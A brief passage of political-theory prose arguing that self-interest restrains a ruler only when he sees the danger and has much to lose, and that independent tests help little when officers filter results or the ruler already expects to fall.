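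Self-interest restrains a ruler only if he recognises the danger and has enough to lose. Independent tests could help him recognise the danger, provided the results reached him without passing through officers afraid to report them. They would do much less to restrain a ruler who already expected to fall, since he might know of a 40% risk of disaster and still accept it.
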